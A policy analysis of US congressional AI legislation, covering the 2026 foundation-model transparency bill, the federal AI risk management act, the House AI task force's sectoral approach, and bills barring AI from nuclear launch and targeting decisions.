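The change from "consider" to "include" probably matters more. Under the 2023 text, the FTC could have considered the whole list and required very little of it. The new list also puts more weight on catastrophic risk. It adds nuclear and radiological weapons, national security and threats to critical infrastructure to the subjects on which developers must explain their models' precautions, and it requires developers to describe how they monitor and respond to harmful incidents.

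The sponsors dropped the requirements to consider how developers label and filter training data, along with the findings about copyright. The 2023 bill cited three lawsuits and was openly intended to help copyright owners enforce their rights. The new text doesn't mention copyright, although Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026) still promoted the bill as useful to "artists and creators".

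### What one developer would have to publish

Take an imaginary company, Juniper, whose chatbot has 25 million monthly users. Its model has 70 billion parameters, and Juniper trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

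This is only about one-sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold, but Juniper's 25 million users would bring it under the 2026 bill anyway. The FTC would settle the details, but Juniper's disclosures might look like this:

| Subject | What Juniper might publish |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Public web pages, licensed news archives and computer code. Juniper stores users' chats for 30 days |
| Size and makeup of the data | 15 trillion tokens, 60% of them in English |
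| Data governance | How staff approve new sources and remove personal information |
| Purpose, limits and history | A general assistant, often wrong about drug doses. Version 3, released in May, with training data up to January |
| Languages | The 40 languages that the model supports |
| Safety standards | How Juniper follows NIST's risk framework or a published specification of how its model should behave |
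| Test results | Benchmark scores, and the model's precautions when someone asks about medicine, nerve agents, elections or loans |
| Computing power | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training, and the computation needed to run the model |

Juniper could put all this in a system card, a document many developers already publish with a new model. It could redact details that would endanger security, such as a way to bypass its safeguards, but would have to note and justify each redaction. If a tutoring company built its own widely used model on Juniper's, the company could link to Juniper's page and describe only its own significant changes.

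Even if the bill had become law on the day Beyer introduced it, the FTC would have had until March 2027 to write the rules, which would have taken effect 90 days later. Developers released several generations of models in less time.

### Trade secrets, small developers and safety

Companies have good reason to worry about their trade secrets. Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that he did not want developers to give away their "secret sauce", including their algorithms. The bill's formal title mentions algorithms, but its disclosure list doesn't require developers to publish them. Developers would have to give only a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their data sources and a "broad" description of the data's size.

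Even broad figures can reveal a model's size, however, which many companies keep secret. A competitor could divide Juniper's training computation by six times its number of training tokens and get 70 billion parameters. The 2026 bill permits redactions for security but not for trade secrets. The FTC could solve much of this problem by accepting ranges instead of exact figures, and Congress could add a narrow exception for trade secrets. With either change, the public could still learn how a company tested its model.

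Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, had a different worry, telling Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed to be more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. Developers already face many copyright suits over their training data, and a published list of sources would help plaintiffs decide whom to sue. The 2023 text supports his reading, because one of its aims was to help copyright owners. But a lawsuit that succeeds because a company broke the law is hardly a reason for secrecy. Levine's argument is stronger when applied to weak suits, which are also expensive, and a vague summary might encourage many of them.

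The burden on small developers depends on which trigger applies. The high user and download thresholds leave out most start-ups. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* described further help for small and new businesses, including a three-month grace period and meetings with a technically skilled FTC representative. But the trigger for risky capabilities has no minimum size. It covers models that are very good at tasks that could pose a "significant risk" to, among other things, consumer protection or civil rights. Many ordinary models with a billion parameters might fit that description, and a five-person company could have trouble telling whether its own did. The FTC would have to notify a developer at least 14 days before taking enforcement action, but a clearer definition would be more helpful than this notice.

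Open-source developers would get much broader relief. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but does not define the phrase. The exemption presumably does not cover a company that lets people download a model but keeps the training data secret, because otherwise the trigger based on downloads would apply to few models. A developer that published everything would be exempt even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public could inspect such a model more easily than a closed one, but the developer could not recall it.

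The most serious objection is that a company could publish everything the rules require and still sell a dangerous model. The law firm Alston & Bird described the bill's purpose as transparency for the public and "not to regulate AI". If a company disclosed that its model readily helped users design nerve agents, the bill would not stop it from releasing the model. The company could also run the tests itself, because the bill accepts internal evaluations as well as outside audits.

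Supporters think disclosure would still change what companies do. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argued that it would push companies to compete on safety. Sen. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and three other senators called for better disclosure in a letter that compared model and system cards to nutrition labels. A label works well when the person reading it is the person at risk. A parent can choose another chatbot, and a hospital can refuse to buy a model that performs badly on medical questions. But someone who dies in an outbreak started with an AI model's help never chose the model, and neither did a loan applicant whose bank used a biased one. These people need regulators, courts or customers to act on the information.

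Beyer complained that the June executive order let companies release powerful models without a meaningful review, but his own transparency bill would not require one either. The bill would give reviewers better evidence and let the FTC punish a developer that hid its test results. That is a substantial improvement for dealing with the ordinary harms Beyer first emphasized, and a first step toward dealing with catastrophic ones. His later proposal with two colleagues to put a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department suggests that he agrees.

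Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist who now leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Bloomberg Government that companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of the FTC writing it, since critics accuse the agency of politicization. Whoever controls the FTC would decide what counts as "sufficiently detailed".

Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, joined the sponsors in early April. By late August, the bill was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026). In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Gold (2026) reported in September that two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Britt, were introducing a transparency bill that the FTC would also enforce.

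### Rules for the government's own AI

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act would apply to government agencies and the contractors that run AI for them. Lieu led the first House version in January 2024, with Beyer and two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU, NUNN, BEYER AND MOLINARO INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL* (2024) noted that Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner had already introduced a companion bill. Lieu, Nunn and Beyer reintroduced it on May 14, 2026, as the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the House Science Committee.

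The bill builds on NIST's voluntary 2023 framework, which divides AI risk management into four functions. An organization *governs* by deciding who is responsible, *maps* where it uses AI and whom that could harm, *measures* the risks, and *manages* them by acting on what it finds. For example, an agency using AI to screen benefit claims might name an official in charge, work out how a wrong refusal would affect claimants, test the error rate for different groups, and send doubtful cases to a person.

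The framework is too general to serve as a set of rules. The 2024 House task force concluded that it "is not a standards document", according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. The 2026 act would therefore require NIST to write more specific standards, with minimum requirements, for the AI that agencies use. NIST would send the standards it judged ready for wide use to the Secretary of Commerce, who can make them binding on agencies. It would also develop standards for testing AI before agencies buy it and for labeling the synthetic content that agencies produce. The act goes further than the task force, which had recommended more *voluntary* guidance.

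The bill exempts national security systems, so it would not govern much of the military and intelligence AI where a failure could be most dangerous. But it improves on the transparency act by requiring agencies to reduce risks as well as describe them. It could also influence private companies without regulating them directly, since a developer that changes a product to win federal contracts may sell the safer version to everyone.

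### What technical study changes

Beyer's classes seem to have made him more confident, and he says he is much better prepared to legislate on AI. It is harder to show that they changed his views. Jay Obernolte has more formal training in the subject than Beyer, with an engineering degree from the California Institute of Technology and a master's in AI from UCLA. He generally favors lighter regulation, and in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* he called for a national approach that "empowers innovation". If technical study led legislators toward strict rules, one would expect Obernolte to be stricter than Beyer. Sanders, who has no technical degree, wants much stricter rules than either of them.

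In 2024, Beyer said the United States was taking "a very light touch" and that none of the 14 bills he expected to pass were specifically regulatory. He also warned against discouraging innovation. Two years later, he was criticizing the White House for letting companies release powerful models without a real review. He had taken more classes at George Mason by then, but models had also become far more capable, and a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Either of those last two changes could explain the shift, so his record doesn't show whether the classes influenced it.

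Study could still help a legislator judge what other people say about AI. Kenneth Lowande, a University of Michigan political scientist, told the Associated Press that members of Congress get much of their informal education from interest groups and lobbyists "banging down their door". Beyer consulted the developers about his 2026 bill and tried to "minimize objections". A member who has trained even a small model can better judge whether a company is unable to summarize its data or just unwilling. A good technical adviser could also make that judgment, though, and members without technical degrees regularly vote on complicated subjects. Obernolte cited Medicaid and Medicare, whose rules he considers harder than computers.

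Beyer and Obernolte disagree partly about questions that a machine-learning course doesn't cover, such as how far Congress should trust federal agencies and whether states should be allowed to write their own AI laws. Their differences over the most powerful models may be narrowing. Obernolte co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which Fortune (2026) listed among bipartisan proposals to oversee frontier AI systems.

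## The House AI task force and its case for using existing agencies

In February 2024, eight months after Lieu proposed a commission of outside experts to study AI, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve sitting House members to a task force on the subject. They wanted to know how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and which guardrails "may be appropriate". Lieu, who had called for a new agency to regulate AI, co-chaired the task force. In December 2024, it recommended leaving most AI regulation to existing agencies.

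### How the task force worked

Jay Obernolte chaired the group, and the leaders chose members from the main committees with jurisdiction over AI, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries. The Democrats included Beyer and his two Democratic partners on the transparency bills, Anna Eshoo and Sara Jacobs, as well as Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist. The Republicans included French Hill of Arkansas, who took over the House committee on banking and finance the following month.

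The members heard from experts as a group and also gathered evidence on their own. Ami Bera, a California Democrat and doctor, asked healthcare organizations for information, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). The experts the members consulted included Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. That February, Beyer called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties".

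The task force members adopted their recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. The members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York progressive, to Michael Cloud, a Texas conservative. A text that both could accept was unlikely to propose a new regulator.

The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quoted a description that listed 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Kudrin and colleagues also counted 66 findings but only 85 recommendations. The figure of 89 is probably right, since it appears to be the task force's own. The report has either 253 or 273 pages, perhaps depending on whether one counts the front matter and all six appendices.

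### The argument for existing agencies

The task force wanted "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", as quoted in Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Seven principles guided its recommendations. Congress should first ask whether an AI problem is new. It should encourage innovation, protect people from harm, and legislate in small steps. The government should set a good example in its own use of AI, existing agencies should regulate AI in the industries they already oversee, and people should stay at the center of AI policy.

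The case for using existing agencies depends largely on whether a problem is new. Suppose a bank's AI model turns down Black applicants who would have got a mortgage if they were white. Federal law has banned racial discrimination in lending for decades, and it applies whether a loan officer or a computer program makes the decision. The bank's regulator may not know how to test the model, but Congress can fix that by paying for specialists. Congress needs to pass a new law only where AI does something existing law doesn't cover.

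Obernolte has often used medicine to make the case. He argues that it is easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration what it doesn't yet know about AI than to teach a new agency what the FDA has learned over decades about keeping patients safe. But Lieu's 2023 op-ed cited the FDA as a precedent for creating a new regulator. Obernolte has the better argument about an AI program that reads X-rays, because most of what could go wrong is medical. Lieu's comparison works better for a general-purpose model, because its developers may not know what it can do until they have tested it, and no existing agency has decades of experience with that problem.

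The chapters on particular industries follow Obernolte's logic. For banking, the task force recommended giving regulators more expertise and keeping existing consumer protections. For healthcare, it wanted Congress to encourage safe and transparent AI and support research. On civil rights, it asked that people stay involved in significant decisions, that those affected by an AI system be able to see how it is used, and that each industry's regulator have the money and knowledge to deal with biased systems. The whole approach depends on this last request, because a regulator that can't afford anyone able to test a lending model will miss the discrimination in the mortgage example, even if it has strong legal powers.

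For the government's own AI, the task force divided the work among existing offices. The White House budget office would set policy, and NIST would give agencies technical help. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, would also have a leading role. Agencies already needed this support, since 20 of the 23 that congressional auditors surveyed were using AI. Kudrin and colleagues noted that the task force also wanted agencies to disclose the data and software behind their systems. If the data was sensitive, an agency could instead describe how it was collected.

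The task force favored a sectoral approach to AI but made an exception for privacy. The United States has separate federal laws for subjects such as health records and children's data but no general privacy law, and states have filled part of the gap with rules that differ from one another. The task force recommended privacy laws that were "generally applicable and technology-neutral" because its members thought more uniform rules would be better for companies and consumers.

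### Legislating in small steps

Obernolte described the report as a roadmap to "both safeguard consumers and foster continued U.S. investment and innovation". "We have been very vocal in the belief that something needs to be done," he told reporters when the task force released it. He meant a series of limited laws, each aimed at a gap that no existing agency could fill.

Lieu explained the slow approach by saying that AI software and hardware were changing so fast that "we don't know what we don't know". If Congress passes a narrow law on, say, sexually explicit deepfakes and gets it wrong, it can amend that law without disturbing the rules for medical devices. A mistake in one large AI statute would affect every industry at once, and companies that had already spent money to comply would resist a correction.

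The task force applied this caution unevenly. It declined to recommend major changes to copyright law while courts were still hearing lawsuits over AI training data. It was more willing to act on deepfakes and considered letting people protect their own likeness. NOTUS reported that the task force also favored a national system for verifying identity online. Foster compared this system to a plan in the European Union and thought it could do more than expose fakes. He blamed identity fraud for much of the $60 billion to $120 billion that he said criminals had stolen from pandemic relief programs.

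Small steps work only if Congress keeps taking them, a drawback Obernolte tends to understate in his argument. A bill on one narrow problem has to get past the same committee chairs and the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate as a broad one. Obernolte partly conceded this drawback at the press conference, where he said the report would be effective only if future Congresses carried out some of its recommendations.

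### What the task force left out

The 15 chapters cover subjects such as data privacy, energy, farming and small business. None is about catastrophic or existential risk, or about frontier models as a group. Beyer had thought it part of his job on the task force to keep the other members from forgetting existential risk, but judging from the chapters they chose, he had little success.

The national security chapter came closest to addressing the risks of advanced AI, but it dealt mainly with the American military's use of AI and competition with China. The task force called AI a dual-use technology, meaning it can both protect and threaten the country. It recommended closer oversight by Congress and more AI training for the Defense Department's workforce. It also warned that American forces had to be able to use AI even where an enemy was trying to stop them.

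The task force dealt more directly with dangerous models in its chapter on open systems. Anyone who has a model's weights, or parameters, can run the model. Publishing them helps researchers and small companies, but the task force acknowledged that criminals could misuse open models and that foreign adversaries could use them to speed up their own work. It still did not find restrictions justified, but left open the possibility of imposing them later.

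The other relevant chapter, on research and standards, called for better ways of evaluating AI, which could help with the most capable models. But a test is of limited use if no agency can act on a bad result. Suppose a company had found in early 2025 that its new chatbot could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Neither the FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, nor bank examiners could have blocked the chatbot's release, and the sectoral approach did not provide anyone else who could.

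Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute praised the task force for rejecting what he called alarmist "AI doom" and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks. Kudrin and colleagues described that preference more narrowly, as part of the task force's advice on deepfakes and other synthetic content, where overreacting could threaten free speech. The preference makes good sense there, because a voter who sees a fake video can be told the truth the next day. It makes much less sense for a pandemic, because thousands of people may be dead by the time the harm is demonstrable.

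The models of 2024 were far weaker than those of 2026, and the task force's members knew their report would become outdated. They also accepted that some AI risks were "truly new" because the technology could do things that nothing could do before. A legislator can follow the report's method and still conclude that frontier models need new rules. Obernolte may have done so, since he later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

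The task force described options for handling state AI laws without choosing one. Congress could impose uniform rules, block state AI laws for a fixed period, or set a federal floor or ceiling. The members noted that states can experiment and tailor their laws to local needs, and they recommended a study of existing and possible rules in different industries. A unanimous recommendation would probably have been hardest to reach on preemption.

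### Was Lieu persuaded?

The report is some distance from Lieu's op-ed of January 2023:

| Question | Lieu in January 2023 | The task force in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate AI | A dedicated agency | Existing agencies, with more expertise |
| What Congress should do first | Set up a commission to design the agency | Pass narrow laws where existing ones fall short |
| Why Congress should be careful | AI is poorly understood, and Congress is slow to fix mistakes | AI is changing fast, and many of its problems aren't new |

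Lieu did not explain the difference when he presented the report. His statement, which the Office of Hakeem Jeffries published, never mentions a new agency. He called the report a product of the members' "shared vision", but he also emphasized how hard it was to find consensus across party lines on something so complex, and described the document as "only the first step". He had probably settled for what the group could agree on, since if he had changed his mind, he would more likely have said why.

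The timing also suggests compromise. Lieu began to soften his position well before the task force existed, since his June 2023 bill to create a commission left open whether the country needed a new agency.

But compromise doesn't explain everything he has said since. He was still not calling for a new agency on December 1, 2026, four weeks after Democrats won the House. If he had been waiting for a better time to propose one, this would have been a reasonable moment. He may have come to agree with Obernolte about existing agencies, or he may have been thinking about the Senate and President Trump. He doesn't seem to have said which.

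### Praise and criticism

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the report in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) because it closely matched the Chamber's own call for regulation by industry and level of risk. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors new technology, told Iyer and Hendrix that the task force had specified what to regulate, who should do it and how. He thought this would avoid overreach by limiting new rules to problems that existing laws don't address. He gave the task force too much credit for specifying how to regulate, at least for frontier models.

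The Center for AI Policy was a small advocacy group that wanted Congress to address the dangers of advanced AI. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, praised the report as a "landmark," singling out its support for standards, evaluations and research, and welcomed its admission that some risks are new. These were modest grounds for praise, but the group hoped to work with the members and had little to gain by attacking them.

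Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, made the sharpest criticism of the sectoral approach. She objected that the task force relied on acting "ex-post", after a product has hurt someone. She wanted developers to meet basic safety and transparency requirements while they were still designing a system, citing social media, where Congress waited and many users were harmed. Access Now, a digital rights group, similarly asked companies to assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it.

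Fazlullah's objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to all sectoral regulation. The FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and aviation regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers. Congress could give other agencies similar powers over AI. But these agencies don't review general-purpose chatbots before release, and the task force didn't propose giving anyone the authority to do so.

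Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, thought the members had described the harms of AI well but done little about them. In her view, they favored rapid adoption even in fields where the benefits of large AI systems were unproven. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty criticized them for relegating competition policy to an appendix, even though a few companies controlled much of the world's chips, data and computing power. She also thought it was wrong to wait for the courts on copyright. She argued that AI companies could deal with the rights to their training data, just as food companies had to work out how to put calorie counts on their packaging.

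Civil rights groups were mostly encouraged, because Republicans and Democrats had agreed in writing that AI systems can discriminate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wanted Congress to follow up by passing the AI Civil Rights Act, which several of these groups supported. Wiley, whom the task force had consulted, found no concrete measures in its report on regular testing or on AI-generated falsehoods about voting. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, argued that the real "x-risk" of AI was the lack of data privacy, which could let someone manipulate public opinion on a large scale. Such manipulation is a serious danger to democracy, but not an existential risk in the usual sense.

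Readers disagreed about what the task force had done on state laws. Castro thought it had highlighted the benefits of a single national framework. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained that it "completely punts" on the issue, and he predicted that a flood of state rules in 2025 could make its other recommendations irrelevant. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union concluded instead that Congress should set minimum standards and let states build on them. Thierer's description of the chapter is more accurate, since its recommendation to commission a study left the issue unresolved.

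In *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), CRA, an association of computing researchers, approved of the task force's attention to research and said that Congress now had to legislate.

### After the report

The task force finished about two and a half weeks before the 118th Congress ended, so any bill would have had to wait for the next one. It did not endorse a specific bill, which made unanimity easier because members could support a recommendation on, for example, AI standards without committing to anyone's wording. This also meant that no legislation was ready when the new Congress met in January 2025.

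The incoming Trump administration wanted lighter regulation, so Kudrin and colleagues doubted that the report would shape what Congress did. Obernolte was already in touch with the new team. NOTUS reported that he planned to meet David Sacks, the investor Trump had picked to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy, on the day the report came out.

Obernolte could not say that day what would happen to the task force. Bera hoped it would continue or become a formal select subcommittee, and believed most members agreed with him. The House did not renew it. Obernolte later asked Republican leaders to set up a special committee on AI, and they do not appear to have answered him publicly. Lieu made a similar appeal in his June 2025 article. The chairs of standing committees are a likely obstacle, because they rarely want to share their subjects with a new panel and AI touches nearly all of those subjects.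 The House Democrats have a commission on AI, but it has no Republican members who could persuade their party.

Lieu also planned to turn the recommendations into a package of bills, which he and Obernolte introduced in April 2026, 16 months after the report. The package mainly covered subjects on which the task force had agreed fairly easily, such as technical standards. Lieu addressed emergencies involving frontier models in his separate shutdown bill.

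## Barring AI from nuclear launch decisions

In April 2023, well before the task force recommended narrow laws, Lieu and Beyer introduced a narrow bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. They introduced it with Ken Buck, the Colorado Republican who soon joined Lieu's commission bill. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders.

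Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and official policy in 2023 already kept people involved in making and carrying out that decision. The sponsors wanted to turn the policy into a law that no later president could cancel alone.

### What the bill would have banned

About half of Markey's version, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), consists of findings, which are non-binding statements of why Congress is passing a law. The most important one quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A person in the loop has to act before the process can continue, whereas a person who only watches a machine and can interrupt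 it is usually called "on the loop".

Two other findings concern foreign governments. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm its policy and ask Russia and China for similar commitments. In February 2023 the State Department issued a declaration that all states should keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

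Several of the bill's findings rely on the laws of war, which forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. One quotes Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, which argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. This is a weak argument for the bill, because a nuclear weapon that destroys a city kills the same civilians whether a president or a computer ordered the attack. The objection therefore applies to nearly any use of the weapon. The danger that a machine will start a war by mistake is a better reason to keep people in charge.

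The bill follows its findings with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Its binding provision would prohibit spending federal money, in any fiscal year, on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress often controls the armed forces through their budget, and officials who knowingly spend money against such a ban can face criminal charges. The bill had no expiry date and no waiver for emergencies.

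### Testing the definitions

The ban depends on two definitions. The bill takes its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition doesn't mention AI, so a simple automatic device could qualify. The bill defines "meaningful human control" as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

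The bill might not have banned a system that launches American missiles by itself if it detects nuclear explosions on American soil and loses contact with the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. The sponsors plainly meant to ban a fully automatic version, and the bill would have done so if the system chose its own targets. But planners usually choose nuclear targets long in advance. If the system only fired missiles at targets already on file, government lawyers could argue that it didn't "select" anything and so was not an autonomous weapons system. The ban would then not apply, even though no person had decided when to attack. The sponsors could have avoided this problem by banning any launch without a human order.

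The bill would have done much less about an AI early-warning system. Suppose the system reports that 200 missiles are incoming, and the president accepts the report and orders a counterattack within minutes. The bill would have allowed this, because a person made the decision and the system didn't select targets or fire anything. Yet the president may have had no practical way to check the report. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and briefing the president use up much of that time.

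Even a very accurate warning system could mislead a president. Suppose the system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then over a million such days it would report one real attack and about 100 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 per day, about 10 alarms in 11 would be real. The president therefore needs to judge the political situation as well as the system's record, with only a few minutes to do so.

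The Nuclear Posture Review's promise was broader than the bill's ban because it also covered actions critical to *informing* the president, which should include checking a warning before passing it on. The sponsors quoted the promise in the bill's findings but left it out of the ban.

An AI-chosen target list that an officer approves is harder to classify. A planning program that only produces lists can't engage a target, so it probably isn't an autonomous weapons system and the ban would not cover it. If the program were part of a system that could also fire, the officer would need real control over the choice of targets. The bill does not specify how much review this requires. An officer with 300 targets to approve in 20 minutes has four seconds for each and can do little except trust the program. Another officer might have a week, the evidence behind each choice and the authority to reject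 any of them. A useful definition would distinguish between these two cases, even though both officers could sign the same form.

The bill deals better with a later rewrite of the directive because it uses the definition in effect on the day the bill becomes law. The Defense Department could not narrow the ban by changing its own policy. If a new directive excluded any weapon that an operator can switch off, the department could apply that definition to its other weapons, but the old one would still govern nuclear launches. The disadvantage is that Congress would have to pass another law to correct an outdated definition.

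In the bill's findings, the sponsors cite the 2012 version of the directive, although the Defense Department had issued a new one on January 25, 2023, three months before they introduced the bill. The mistake would have had no legal effect, because the ban itself refers to whichever version was in force when the bill became law.

### Does the country need a law?

Supporters of a law can point out that the next president can replace a posture review, and the Defense Department can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. Both chambers would have to vote to repeal a permanent spending ban, normally with 60 votes in the Senate, so the change would at least be public. This matters more for nuclear weapons than for most policies because command systems are secret, and voters might not find out about a change until something went wrong.

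As opponents can point out, the law would probably change nothing in the short run, because no president has wanted to give the launch decision to a machine. But Congress already writes detailed rules for nuclear forces that match current practice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, every yearly defense law since fiscal 2017 had barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, and in December 2025 Congress made that minimum permanent. The rule that a person must decide to launch the missiles deserves a permanent law as much as the minimum does.

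The sponsors' argument about Russia and China is less convincing. American diplomats could more easily ask for a promise that their own country had put into law. But in November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Congress had passed no ban. Verifying such a promise is also much harder than obtaining it. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show what software connects them to a command center. A U.S. law would not help with that, and Russian officials who distrust the United States might not believe that the Pentagon was obeying it.

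A few strategists see some value in automatic retaliation. An enemy may be more tempted to launch a surprise attack if it thinks the attack could kill the president and cut off communications, and a machine certain to strike back would remove that temptation. The United States can get most of that benefit more safely from its missile submarines. They are very hard to find, so their crews could retaliate after an attack on Washington. An automatic system would make retaliation somewhat more certain, but a software error in it could start a nuclear war.

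Under the 2023 bill, the armed forces could still use AI to protect communications, analyze satellite images or predict when an old warhead needs repair, because none of these programs selects and engages targets. The bill's narrow scope leaves little reason to worry that it would block useful AI, but it also means the bill does little about bad advice from AI.

AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war by giving bad advice than by making the launch decision itself. A president is unlikely to hand over that decision, but may well come to rely on software that summarizes intelligence, estimates an enemy's intentions and recommends a response. A ban on AI launches could even make people complacent about these systems, since officials could truthfully say that a human was in charge. This is a good reason to add rules on testing warning systems and confirming their reports with independent sensors,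 but not to leave out the ban. The ban would impose almost no burden and would prevent the worst case, in which AI launches the weapons itself.

### The policy statement of 2024

In 2023, Lieu and Markey also proposed two amendments to add the ban to the NDAA, the yearly defense bill. Neither put a ban into law, and the stand-alone bill lapsed in January 2025.

By then Congress had passed a weaker provision, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which became law in December 2024. It states that using AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". This covers how weapons function, how messages from commanders are checked, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

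Unlike the 2023 bill, Section 1638 directly addresses the checking of launch orders. If the military used an AI program to confirm that an order came from the president, an enemy might fool it with a forged message. The 2023 ban probably wouldn't apply, because officers would still turn the keys and people might have chosen every target.

But the section has no spending ban, penalty or reporting requirement. An official who ignored it would be violating declared U.S. policy and could expect angry questions from Congress, but probably nothing worse. The section also mentions only the execution of a president's decision, not the advice that leads to it. Elsewhere in the section, Congress praises AI's potential to strengthen early-warning networks, improve planning and model how aging weapons will behave.

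The next defense law, which President Trump signed in December 2025, does not appear to have gone further on this question. The Federation of American Scientists described the law's main nuclear provisions without mentioning any on AI. LawAI, a legal research group, listed the law's notable AI provisions, including a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons and a steering committee on the future of AI.

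### New bills in 2026

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, was one of several senators who took up military AI in 2026. She introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The bill would also limit domestic surveillance and require human judgment when autonomous weapons use lethal force. In extraordinary circumstances, the defense secretary could waive the rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nuclear ban.

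Slotkin's addition of "detonating" makes clear that the ban covers bombs dropped from aircraft, which "launch" might not. But her use of "execution" is ambiguous. If an AI system decided to attack and human crews carried out its order, the Pentagon could argue that people had executed the launch. The word might also rule out harmless software, such as a program that uses AI to check a missile for faults during the countdown. The 2023 bill avoided both problems because its test was who controlled the weapon.

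Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill on June 2 that would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill addresses a danger that would remain if AI were banned only from launching the weapons. A president might decide to use a single weapon against a remote military base, and a bad recommendation from a planning program could lead to a strike near a city instead. But AI might also help planners find targets with fewer civilians nearby, and a broad ban could prevent that too. Requiring people to review the evidence behind each target would keep more of the benefit, provided they had enough time to do it.

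The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but has no ban on AI targeting. The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | Launching a nuclear weapon | Choosing nuclear targets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | No federal money for autonomous weapons systems without meaningful human control | Same ban | Would have been binding, but lapsed |
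| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense law | People should take positive action to carry out the president's decision | No rule | Policy statement, in force |
| Slotkin's 2026 bill | No AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" | No specific rule | Binding if enacted |
| Senate committee's 2026 text | No AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate | No ban | Binding if enacted |

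The committee's wording handles automatic retaliation better than the 2023 bill did. A machine that launched missiles after losing contact with Washington would be deciding to launch, even if people had chosen all its targets years earlier. The wording would not stop a president from accepting an AI system's warning, or an officer from approving its list of targets.

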